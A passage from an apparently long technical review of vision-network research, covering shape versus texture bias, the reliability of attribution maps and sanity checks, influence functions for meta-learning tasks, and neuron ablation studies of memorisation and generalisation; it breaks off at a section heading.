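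However, Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the method of comparison. Gaussian blur also softens edges, and in Burgert and colleagues' measurements it preserved 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for bilateral filtering. Warping, unlike shuffling, does not cut the image into pieces. It is therefore unclear how much of the reversal comes from matching the damage. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and measurements they used.

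### What the cue-conflict score hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often cannot identify the cues in cue-conflict images. In an image of a keyboard with elephant texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable. They asked 88 people to identify cues and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

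The usual scoring also counts only a few of the 1,000 categories that an ImageNet network can output. If a network scores rabbit highest and cat second, and only cat is among those few, the test records "cat". With all labels allowed, the top label from convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With restricted labels, these figures rose to 20% and 30%.

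The ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. One that names them in 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8, though it recognises each cue ten times as often. A training method can therefore raise the ratio just by making a network worse at recognising texture.

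Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten of these, such as clock and hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. The images present each cue in as pure a form as possible. For each cue, the score is a sensitivity:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct label when all of the network's labels are ranked by score. If the correct label comes 1st, 2nd and 10th on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Kim and colleagues still calculate a preference, by dividing one sensitivity by the sum of both, but they report it alongside the sensitivities.

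ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 on the cue-conflict images to 0.49, or almost no preference, in REFINED-BIAS. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, appears to increase shape preference strongly on the cue-conflict images, but in REFINED-BIAS it has no significant effect on preference and does not make networks more sensitive to either cue. Training on images blended together or partly masked makes networks more sensitive to both cues.

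But Kim and colleagues measure how well a network recognises each cue from a clean example, rather than which cue it follows when the two conflict. The shape and texture images come from different categories, so the 0.49 also depends on how hard clocks are to recognise compared with strawberries, and it could change with other categories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the shape images may not capture depth or viewpoint, and that the texture images may still contain traces of shape.

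### The same pieces in a different order

A network could score well on all of these shape tests by recognising parts, without using the arrangement of the whole object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested directly whether models use this arrangement in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Each of their visual anagrams consists of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

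They made the anagrams with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At each step, it makes one prediction for the image as a wolf and another for the rearranged image as an elephant. The program puts the elephant prediction back into the original order and combines it with the wolf prediction, so the pieces gradually form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

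A network earns a point only if it classifies both images of a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs (1/9 × 1/9). ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, which also suggests that a network can't solve the task by using the seams where pieces meet.

The best models came close to people. SigLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions, scored 77.78%, while a transformer of the same size trained on category labels scored 23.61%, although their ImageNet accuracies were similar (74.96% and 76.35%). The scores quoted here are all multiples of 1/72, so they probably come from 72 pairs. With so few pairs, a gap of a few points between two models means little, but a gap of 54 points is large enough to be meaningful. Doshi and colleagues caution that their images reflect what the diffusion model tends to generate.

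Training on stylised images made networks classify by shape rather than texture more often, but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The ResNet-50 that reached a shape bias of 81% in 2018 may therefore have learned to use the outlines of parts rather than the form of the whole object.

### Where the findings conflict

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 gives different answers to them:

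| Question | Test | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue wins a conflict? | Cue-conflict images | Texture, in 78% of the answers that match either cue |
| Which cue does the network need? | Remove one cue from ordinary photographs | Keeps 28% of its accuracy without local shape and 80% without texture |
| Which cue can be read from its layers? | Linear probes on a late layer | Both: shape with 66% accuracy and texture with 81%, against 6% for guessing |

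These results are compatible, because a network could need small shapes to recognise ordinary photographs, classify by texture when the texture covers the whole image, and carry more information about shape than its answers reflect. Hermann and colleagues, who ran the probes, also found that shape was harder to read from ResNet-50's features after the final pooling step, which averages them over all positions.

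The two papers with opposite titles agree that global shape matters little to these networks. Geirhos and colleagues made this claim, and Burgert and colleagues found that their basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when they broke up global shape. The low anagram score also fits this. The papers still disagree about whether the local features that the network uses are mainly shapes or textures.

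Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. give opposite answers here to the same question, which cue the network needs. Running both sets of alterations at matched levels of damage would show whether the choice of alteration or the matching explains the disagreement. Until then, neither "local shape" nor "texture" is a safe general answer for ordinary photographs.

### Does more shape bias improve generalisation?

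When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary and stylised images together, its error on a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, such as noise, snow and blur, fell from 76.7 to 69.3. They attributed the improvement to the network's greater use of shape, since noise disturbs a surface more than an outline. However, stylised training also shows the network far more varied images, which could reduce the error by itself.

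In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) distinguished between these explanations. They trained small ResNets on different kinds of image from 20 ImageNet categories, then added ordinary photographs for a final round of training. They then counted how often the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images by shape or by texture, and measured the networks' accuracy on corrupted photographs.

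| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Networks trained on edge drawings gave more shape answers than networks trained on stylised photographs, but they were slightly less accurate on corrupted images than networks trained on photographs alone. The most robust network gave relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 categories and larger networks.

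They also retrained the photograph-trained network on blurred images, changing only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature and leaving all the filters unchanged. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, which suggests that the network already computed useful features but gave them too little weight. The method is not a practical remedy, because the network was trained on the same corruption it was tested on.

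Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Networks more biased towards shape over texture were less accurate on held-out images like those in ImageNet. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 0.5 did best on adversarial examples and on images such as sketches and cartoons. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only with performance on images of the latter kind, and only moderately. Gavrikov and Keuper note that their data can neither prove nor rule out a causal link.

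Shape bias should help with sketches, because a sketch has none of the textures found in photographs. Hermann and colleagues' most shape-biased network classified 30.5% of sketches correctly, compared with 22.4% for their baseline, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Kim and colleagues disagree about accuracy on ordinary photographs. They too found that ResNet-50s with more texture preference were more accurate when they measured preference on the cue-conflict images. But when they measured it with REFINED-BIAS, the more accurate networks had more shape preference and were also more sensitive to both cues. Whether shape preference goes with higher or lower accuracy therefore depends on how one measures it, so this relationship is a poor reason to train networks to prefer shape.

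The anagram score may be a better guide to robustness to noise. Across Doshi and colleagues' models, it had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness, compared with 0.62 for bias towards shape over texture. But those models differ in architecture, training method and amount of data, any of which could improve both the anagram score and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations reported in earlier work disappeared once they held the architecture fixed, and no one has yet shown that the anagram score's correlation holds under the same control.

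## How can a single decision be traced to pixels, examples and training tasks?

Shape bias and anagram scores summarise a network's behaviour over many images, but a doctor who doubts one diagnosis needs to know what led to it. For a convolutional network, the usual tool is an attribution map, which estimates how much each region of the image contributed to the decision. A meta-learner's decision also depends on the examples in its support set and on its training tasks, so researchers have tried to trace decisions to those as well.

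### Four ways to score pixels

Occlusion covers part of an image and runs the network again. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, and the probability falls to 0.30 when a grey patch covers the dog's head. The head's score is the drop, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Repeating this with the patch in every position produces a map of scores. The method can take hundreds of runs per image, and it can miss evidence that occurs twice. If either of two wheels is enough to identify a car, covering one at a time changes little, so both wheels get low scores.

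The calculation that gradient descent uses for weights can also give the derivative of a class score S with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂x. This input gradient estimates how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. However, it can be a poor guide to a pixel's whole contribution. Suppose the score depends on one pixel x, rises as 2x until x = 0.5, and then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

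Integrated gradients address this problem, called saturation, by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, to the actual image x:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1, and multiplying it by x − x̄ = 1 gives an attribution of 1, the whole rise in the score. For a full image, the attributions of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄), but they depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution because x − x̄ = 0, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

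Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. It gives the feature map Aᵏ of each filter k a weight, the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

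For example, suppose two 2 by 2 feature maps are [2, 0; 0, 0], with weight 0.5, and [0, 0; 0, 4], with weight −0.25, where semicolons separate the rows. Their weighted sum is [1, 0; 0, −1]. Setting the −1 to zero leaves [1, 0; 0, 0], so the map highlights the top left quarter of the image. Real maps are also coarse, and those for VGG-16 have 14 by 14 cells, each covering a square 16 pixels wide.

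Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. But removing them also hides evidence against the class. In many networks, the head averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights, so the values before ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. In the example, they add up to zero, so the evidence against the class exactly cancels the evidence for it, but the finished map shows only the evidence for it.

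### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

These methods can give different maps for the same decision, and for ordinary photographs nobody knows the correct one. A map that highlights the dog looks convincing, but if the network recognises dogs by the lawn around them, a correct map would highlight the lawn. (Maps of this kind have in fact helped to expose shortcuts.)

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimum requirement for saliency maps, which is that they should change when the network's learned weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights of an Inception network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but could learn nothing general about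 the classes, so their maps should differ from those of normally trained networks.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, failed both. Its maps are sharp, but they stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores, but maps of the absolute scores still showed the outline of a bird after several more blocks of layers were randomised. The outline remained partly because the formula multiplies the gradients by the image.

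Two later papers dispute how much the test can establish. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that if an image contains a single centred digit, a trained network should rely on the digit and an untrained one may well respond to it too, so similar maps would be correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a particular group of five classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the untrained one, so its maps did depend on the weights.

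Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the test's scoring because it rewards maps for changing, so a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score. They also show that randomising the upper layers changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output. In ResNets, extra connections carry activations around each layer, so the class scores can stay similar after one layer is randomised, in which case a faithful map should stay similar too.

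Binder and colleagues also hid regions of images in the order given by each map and measured how the output changed. By this measure, guided backpropagation was clearly better than input gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. The randomisation test can still reject a method that gives the same map for two networks known to rely on different parts of an image, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

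### Covered images are unusual images

Tests that hide regions share a problem with occlusion. A network trained on ordinary photographs has probably never processed one with a grey square in the middle, so the covered image is out of distribution. The fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may come from the edges and corners that the square adds rather than from the missing head. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results depend on the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the probability of the predicted class or the true one.

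One remedy is to retrain the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the highest-scoring pixels from the images and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy must mean that the removed pixels carried information about the class. Several attribution methods did hardly better than a random ranking of pixels. But the new network is not the one that made the original decision. If the first network recognised cats by fur, and the maps correctly highlight fur, the second can learn to use outlines and remain accurate. The benchmark would then give faithful maps a low score.

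Infilling keeps the original network and replaces the hidden region with something less conspicuous than a grey square. Binder and colleagues used a blurred copy of the same region, and a method called ROAD uses replacements meant to keep the image close to the training data. An image generator could go further and fill in a plausible background, but it might also restore the hidden evidence. Given a dog's body, it may well add a head, and the probability would then stay high even though the head mattered.

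### Do attribution maps help people to spot mistakes?

Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave the same answers. This finding doesn't settle whether a map can reveal that a particular answer is wrong, which is a more important question in a hospital.

The most thorough recent test is by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per model on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. Roughly half to two thirds of the findings the models reported were false alarms.

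The researchers summarised each map by its enrichment, the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 80% of the attribution falls in a chest that fills half the image, the enrichment is 1.6. They then measured how often a correct report had higher enrichment than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and had been tuned at the first hospital.

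| X-rays from | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was informative only in Hanoi, and there it made the combined detector worse. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi more concentrated maps went with fewer errors. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal comes from a different mix of findings. Across both models and all sites, their results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011.

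These maps had passed the randomisation test. When the network's head was given random weights, their average correlation with the originals was only 0.03. A map can therefore depend on what the network learned and still not show that a prediction is wrong. This makes sense because a confident false alarm also relies on strong evidence somewhere in the chest.

The study's main weakness is that enrichment is a crude summary. A map that highlights the wrong lung can score as high as one that highlights the correct lung, and a radiologist might notice the difference. Radiologists supplied the correct answers for Stanford and Hanoi, but the study did not test how radiologists would use the maps. The maps might not have helped them, since the peak of DenseNet's map fell inside the area marked by experts for only 57.5% of the Stanford findings used as a benchmark, compared with 88.8% for other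 radiologists.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 200 people and controlled how correct the explanations were. Participants saw wavy curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random fluctuations. A simulated AI classified each curve by which of the two it contained, and a coloured band showed where that feature was. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants had to predict the AI's answers.

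When the band was in exactly the right place, people were correct 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% when 85% of the band was in the right place, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. So accurate maps help, but moderately inaccurate ones may be almost useless. Even with perfect maps, only 14 of 51 people could say afterwards that the AI was using peaks and valleys. The band showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what mattered there. The same difficulty could arise with photographs, although people can also use what they know about the objects in them.

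*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people predicted a classifier's answers less well after seeing uninformative maps than when they saw no explanation.

### Reading a few-shot decision from its examples

In a meta-learner that compares features, the explanation might simply be part of the calculation. In a prototypical network, the average of the features f(x) over class k's support images is the prototype pₖ, and the distances d between the query and the prototypes give the probabilities:

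P(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), pₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), pⱼ))

If the query is at distances of 1 and 2 from the prototypes of two classes, the exponentials of the negative distances are 0.37 and 0.14, so the nearer class gets a probability of 0.73. The network chose this class because the query was closer to its prototype, but the prototype is a list of perhaps 1,600 numbers that nobody can interpret.

Sandoval-Segura and Lawson (2022) made prototypes visible in *AutoProtoNet* by adding a decoder, a second network that turns features back into an image. They trained both networks together to classify queries and reconstruct the input images. This did not reduce accuracy. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, AutoProtoNet scored 70.6% and an ordinary prototypical network scored 70.2%.

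They also showed how a person could use the pictures to correct a prototype. They photographed five kinds of household object and deliberately used the back of a frying pan as the only support image for its class. The network classified 80% of 50 test photographs correctly and got all ten frying pans wrong. They then took a better photograph of a pan, decoded a series of points between the old prototype and the new image's features, and picked one by eye as the new prototype, which raised accuracy to 98%.

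This is a good demonstration of a repair but weak evidence for the explanation. The researchers had planted the fault, and it was visible in the support photograph itself. They also did not report the accuracy from simply replacing the old photograph with the new one, so the decoded pictures may have contributed nothing.

The AutoProtoNet paper also trained a baseline autoencoder, a network that only learns to reconstruct images. Its prototypes looked about as good as AutoProtoNet's, but classifying by distance in its feature space scored only 36.8% on the same miniImageNet tasks. A recognisable picture therefore shows that the features contain enough information to draw the object, but not which features make two images close.

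De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, trace decisions to particular pixels of the support images. In few-shot segmentation, the model gets an image in which someone has outlined, say, a cat, and must mark every pixel that belongs to a cat in the query. Many such models compare each position in the query with each position in the support image. The researchers' method, AffEx, reads these similarity scores directly:

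1. For each query position, it converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 over the whole support set.
2. It divides each support position's share by the total that this position receives from the entire query, so that positions similar to everything don't dominate.
3. It averages the results over the region that the model marked as cat, and then over the model's layers.
4. It makes the values outside the outlined object negative.

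To test the maps, De Marinis and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 1% of support pixels, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the segmentation became. Accuracy is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The table shows the drop in accuracy for one model, DCAMA, with one support image from the COCO dataset, and a smaller drop is better. LIME hides segments of an image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output.

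| How the pixels were chosen | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Input gradients | 33.9 |
| At random | 33.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.2 |
| Noisy copy of the outline | 27.1 |
| LIME | 26.4 |
| AffEx | 17.2 |

Input gradients did no better than chance, and both gradient methods did worse than a baseline that just favours pixels inside the outline. AffEx also performed best on three other models built around matching. The researchers acknowledge that zeroed pixels are unlike anything in the training data, so the size of these losses is uncertain.

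AffEx did much worse on two models, GF-SAM and Matcher, which use similarity only to pick a few points and then pass them to a separate network that segments whole objects. On these, the noisy outline beat AffEx in seven of eight comparisons at the 1% level. De Marinis and colleagues then weakened the stronger half of the similarity scores within the outline. This reduced accuracy by 31% for GF-SAM and 24% for Matcher, compared with 58% for DCAMA and 83% for another matching model. When much of the output depends on a later stage, the similarity scores explain only part of the decision.

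A person can check an explanation by similarity if the answer depends on the similarity and they can find out what makes the two things similar. Prototypical networks meet the first condition by design, but the second is harder to meet. In the experiment by Ritter and colleagues, Inception gave the tuning fork the label of its nearest neighbour. The distances fully explained this choice, but they didn't show whether shape or colour had made the neighbour near. AffEx narrows the question to a region of the support image, but the similarity could still come from that region's shape, colour or texture.

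The practical test is to change the support example and see whether the answer changes as expected. Few-shot models suit this test because switching to a new support set takes far less computation than training a new model. In an example from De Marinis and colleagues, DCAMA had marked areas of a query image that did not belong to the object, and AffEx showed which part of the support image these mistakes depended on. When the researchers restricted the outline in the support image to the part that matched the query, the mistakes decreased.

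### Influence functions

Support examples cannot explain why a model treats two images as similar, because the model learned its features in training. The direct way to measure what one training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining.

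Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss L(θ) over n examples z₁, …, zₙ, where l(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on one example. Now give example j slightly more weight, so that training minimises

L(θ) + (ε/n) l(zⱼ, θ)

At the new minimum θ̂(ε), the gradient must be zero:

∇L(θ̂(ε)) + (ε/n) ∇l(zⱼ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ̂/dε + (1/n) ∇l(zⱼ, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇l(zⱼ, θ̂)

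H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Giving example j more emphasis in training moves the model's weights in a direction that reduces the loss on that example, and moves them further where the loss is flatter. Multiplying this change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on the test example's loss. A negative value means that example j helps, because more emphasis on it would reduce the test loss.

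As a small example, suppose the model is a single number θ fitted to two training values, 1 and 3, with squared error as the loss. The best θ is 2. The Hessian is 2 and the gradient for the value 3 is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2, so the influence of that value is −(1/2) × (1/2) × (−2) = 0.5. Removing it corresponds to ε = −1, which predicts θ = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Refitting without it gives θ = 1. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it is exact only for very small changes in a training value's weight.

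### From training examples to training tasks

A meta-learner is trained on tasks, so *TLXML* (Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the influence of whole tasks. The paper also argues that users can understand a past task more easily than a single image or pixel.

Let ω be the parameters that meta-training learns, called meta-parameters. In MAML these are the starting weights, and in a prototypical network they are the weights of the body. An adaptation step A combines ω with the support set of task i to produce an adapted model θ̂ⁱ. For MAML, A is a step of gradient descent. For a prototypical network, it computes the prototypes and leaves the weights alone. If Lʲ is the adapted model's loss on the queries of training task j, and there are M training tasks, the same derivation as before gives the influence of task j on the meta-parameters:

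I_meta(j) = −(1/M) H⁻¹ ∂Lʲ/∂ω

Here H contains the second derivatives of the average task loss with respect to ω. The effect on a new task i follows from the chain rule:

I_perf(i, j) = ∂Lⁱ/∂θ · ∂A/∂ω · I_meta(j)

Giving more weight to training task j shifts the meta-parameters, which changes how the model adapts to task i and therefore its loss on that task. Only the calculation of the shift, I_meta, needs the training data, so a device could store the I_meta values and explain later decisions without keeping the training tasks.

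The Hessian takes a lot of computation because ω affects the loss through the adaptation. It requires second derivatives of every adapted weight with respect to every pair of meta-parameters. With p weights and q meta-parameters, the number of terms grows as pq², which is 8 trillion for a MAML network with 20,000 of each. Mitsuka and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which keeps products of first derivatives and drops the terms with second derivatives. This reduces the number of terms to pq, or 400 million for the same network. The approximation is good when the trained model fits the distribution of tasks well.

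A second problem is that H often has no inverse. Large networks can usually change in some directions without affecting the training loss, and the formula would divide by zero in those flat directions. Mitsuka and colleagues replace the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts H only in the other directions.

### How good are the task scores?

In their first experiment, Mitsuka and colleagues used MAML to train a network with 1,285 parameters until it had memorised 128 tasks, then tested it on those same tasks. Each task should have had the highest influence on itself, but with the original formula its average rank was 12.6, where 0 is the top. This was probably because training had not reached a true minimum, since the loss curved downwards in 92 directions. When they left out those directions, every task ranked first for itself, and still did when they kept only the 64 most strongly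 curved directions.

The other experiments are closer to normal use, but their results are weaker. The researchers replaced 1,024 of the 8,192 training tasks with tasks made of noise images. They then checked, for each of 128 test tasks, whether the real training tasks had a higher average score than the noise tasks. Guessing would succeed for 64 of the 128 test tasks.

| Meta-learner | Images | Tests in which real tasks scored higher (of 128) |
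|---|---|---|
| MAML | miniImageNet | 85.6 |
| MAML | Omniglot | 94.0 |
| Prototypical network | miniImageNet | 95.6 |
| Prototypical network | Omniglot | 81.2 |

The figures, averaged over five training runs, are well above chance. But in a quarter to over a third of the tests, pure noise appeared more helpful than real images, so a user who asked about one decision could easily get a misleading answer.

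Training tasks that shared broad categories with the test task also scored higher on average in 60% to 66% of 1,024 tests. Task2Vec, an older method of measuring how similar tasks are, did about as well when it had enough computing time, but took three to five times as long per set of explanations. This time comparison excludes the time TLXML takes to compute I_meta.

Mitsuka and colleagues also used the scores to improve a MAML model without retraining it. They shifted its meta-parameters by a multiple of I_meta to reduce the influence of the 2,048 lowest-scoring training tasks. The best shift raised accuracy from 66.3% to 67.4%. But they had calculated the scores from losses on test tasks, so the gain on unrelated tasks might be smaller.

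The same experiment comes closest to checking the estimates against real retraining. A shift equivalent to removing the 2,048 tasks gave 66.9%, and retraining without them gave 66.7%. The two figures agree, but both are close to the original 66.3%, and the retrained models varied by about a percentage point from run to run. A stricter test would be to remove tasks with a large predicted effect and check whether retraining produces it. The largest networks in these experiments had about 28,000 parameters, so it is also unclear whether the method works on a network the size of AlexNet, for which even the less demanding calculation would involve about 4 × 10¹⁵ terms.

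## What happens when neurons are deleted from a trained network?

Ablation, here the deletion of neurons, can show which internal parts a network depends on, much as brain lesions can in neuroscience. Ritter and colleagues suggested ablation as the next step after their shape test. A year later, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used it in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* to test whether networks that generalise well depend less on individual units, and whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others.

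### Removing units in random order

A unit here is a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole feature map in a convolutional layer. Morcos and colleagues ablated a unit by clamping its output to zero for every image, so it passed on no information about the image. The rest of the network ran as usual.

Removing one unit rarely changes a network's accuracy much, so researchers removed more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. For example, a network that classifies ten kinds of object might start at 100% accuracy, fall to 90% after losing a quarter of its units and to 40% after losing half, and end at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. The more a network depends on particular units, the sooner its curve falls and the smaller the area under it. The researchers used several random orders per network because a single order might happen to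 remove an important unit early.

The "single directions" in the title can be single units or mixtures of units. The activations of a layer with 100 units are a point in a 100-dimensional space, where each unit is one axis. A mixture, such as half of one unit's activation plus half of another's, is also a direction in that space. Clamping single units tests only the axes, so the researchers also added random noise to all the units at once.

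They studied three kinds of network: a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST; an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes; and a 50-layer ResNet, trained on ImageNet. When comparing these with memorising networks, they removed feature maps only from the last three layers of the two convolutional networks.

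### Networks that can only memorise

The comparison builds on *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Gradient descent with its usual settings fitted these labels perfectly. As the share of random labels approached 100%, error on new CIFAR-10 images approached 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

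*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. According to classical theory, a network generalises well if it can express only fairly simple rules, but such a network could not have fitted random labels. The same architecture can evidently either generalise or memorise, and its accuracy on the training images is nearly perfect in both cases. (A meta-learner can memorise too, in its case whole training tasks.)

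Morcos and colleagues expected deletion to distinguish networks that memorise from networks that generalise. A network that memorises must store something about each image separately, so it should use more of its capacity, and deleting random neurons should be more likely to remove something it needs. They trained networks with different fractions of the labels shuffled and measured accuracy on the training images, since a network trained on random labels has nothing to generalise.

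The networks trained on shuffled labels failed after fewer deletions in all three settings. Those trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also more sensitive to noise. The study presents the gap as curves, without a summary number. Shuffling more of the labels did not always make a network fail sooner.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured a related difference between images within one network. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Then, for each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 wrongly labelled training images, they zeroed the most important channels (feature maps) one by one until the prediction changed. This took an average of 15.7 channels for the correctly labelled images and 5.1 for the wrongly labelled ones.

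They conclude that a few units hold each memorised answer. But a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" still has a cat's features, so much of the network probably raises the score for "cat", and the score for "truck" may be only slightly higher. If so, deleting a few units could easily change the answer, wherever the network stores the memory.

Maini and colleagues also trained networks in which some units were active only for particular training images. Switching these units off reduced accuracy on mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. Training can therefore confine memorisation to chosen units, though the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training does.

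*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) finds that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images, so they are not pure lookup tables either. What they learn can help or hurt when they are later trained on something else. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) finds that their answers to new images are confident but depend on the random starting weights. Because networks trained on random labels differ from ordinary networks in several ways, a fairer test compares networks trained on the same correct labels.

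### Networks trained on the same data

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical architecture on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The five that generalised best withstood neuron deletion better than the five that generalised worst.

They also trained 192 networks with 96 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The area under the deletion curve had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area each time. It was the most accurate of the 48 in 13% of draws, among the top five in 83% and among the top ten in 98%. Guessing would achieve about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network was one percentage point less accurate than the best of the 48, so the method could help someone who has too few labelled images to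 set any aside for testing.

The measure also tracked overfitting within a single training run. On MNIST, the area began to shrink when the test loss started to diverge from the training loss. In a CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728.

These correlations don't show that dependence on a few units causes poor generalisation. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate among the 200 networks to make them generalise differently, and the learning rate may also affect robustness to deletion directly. The test images also came from the same source as the training images. The researchers leave open whether the relationship holds for out-of-distribution data or more complicated datasets.

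### Dropout and batch normalisation

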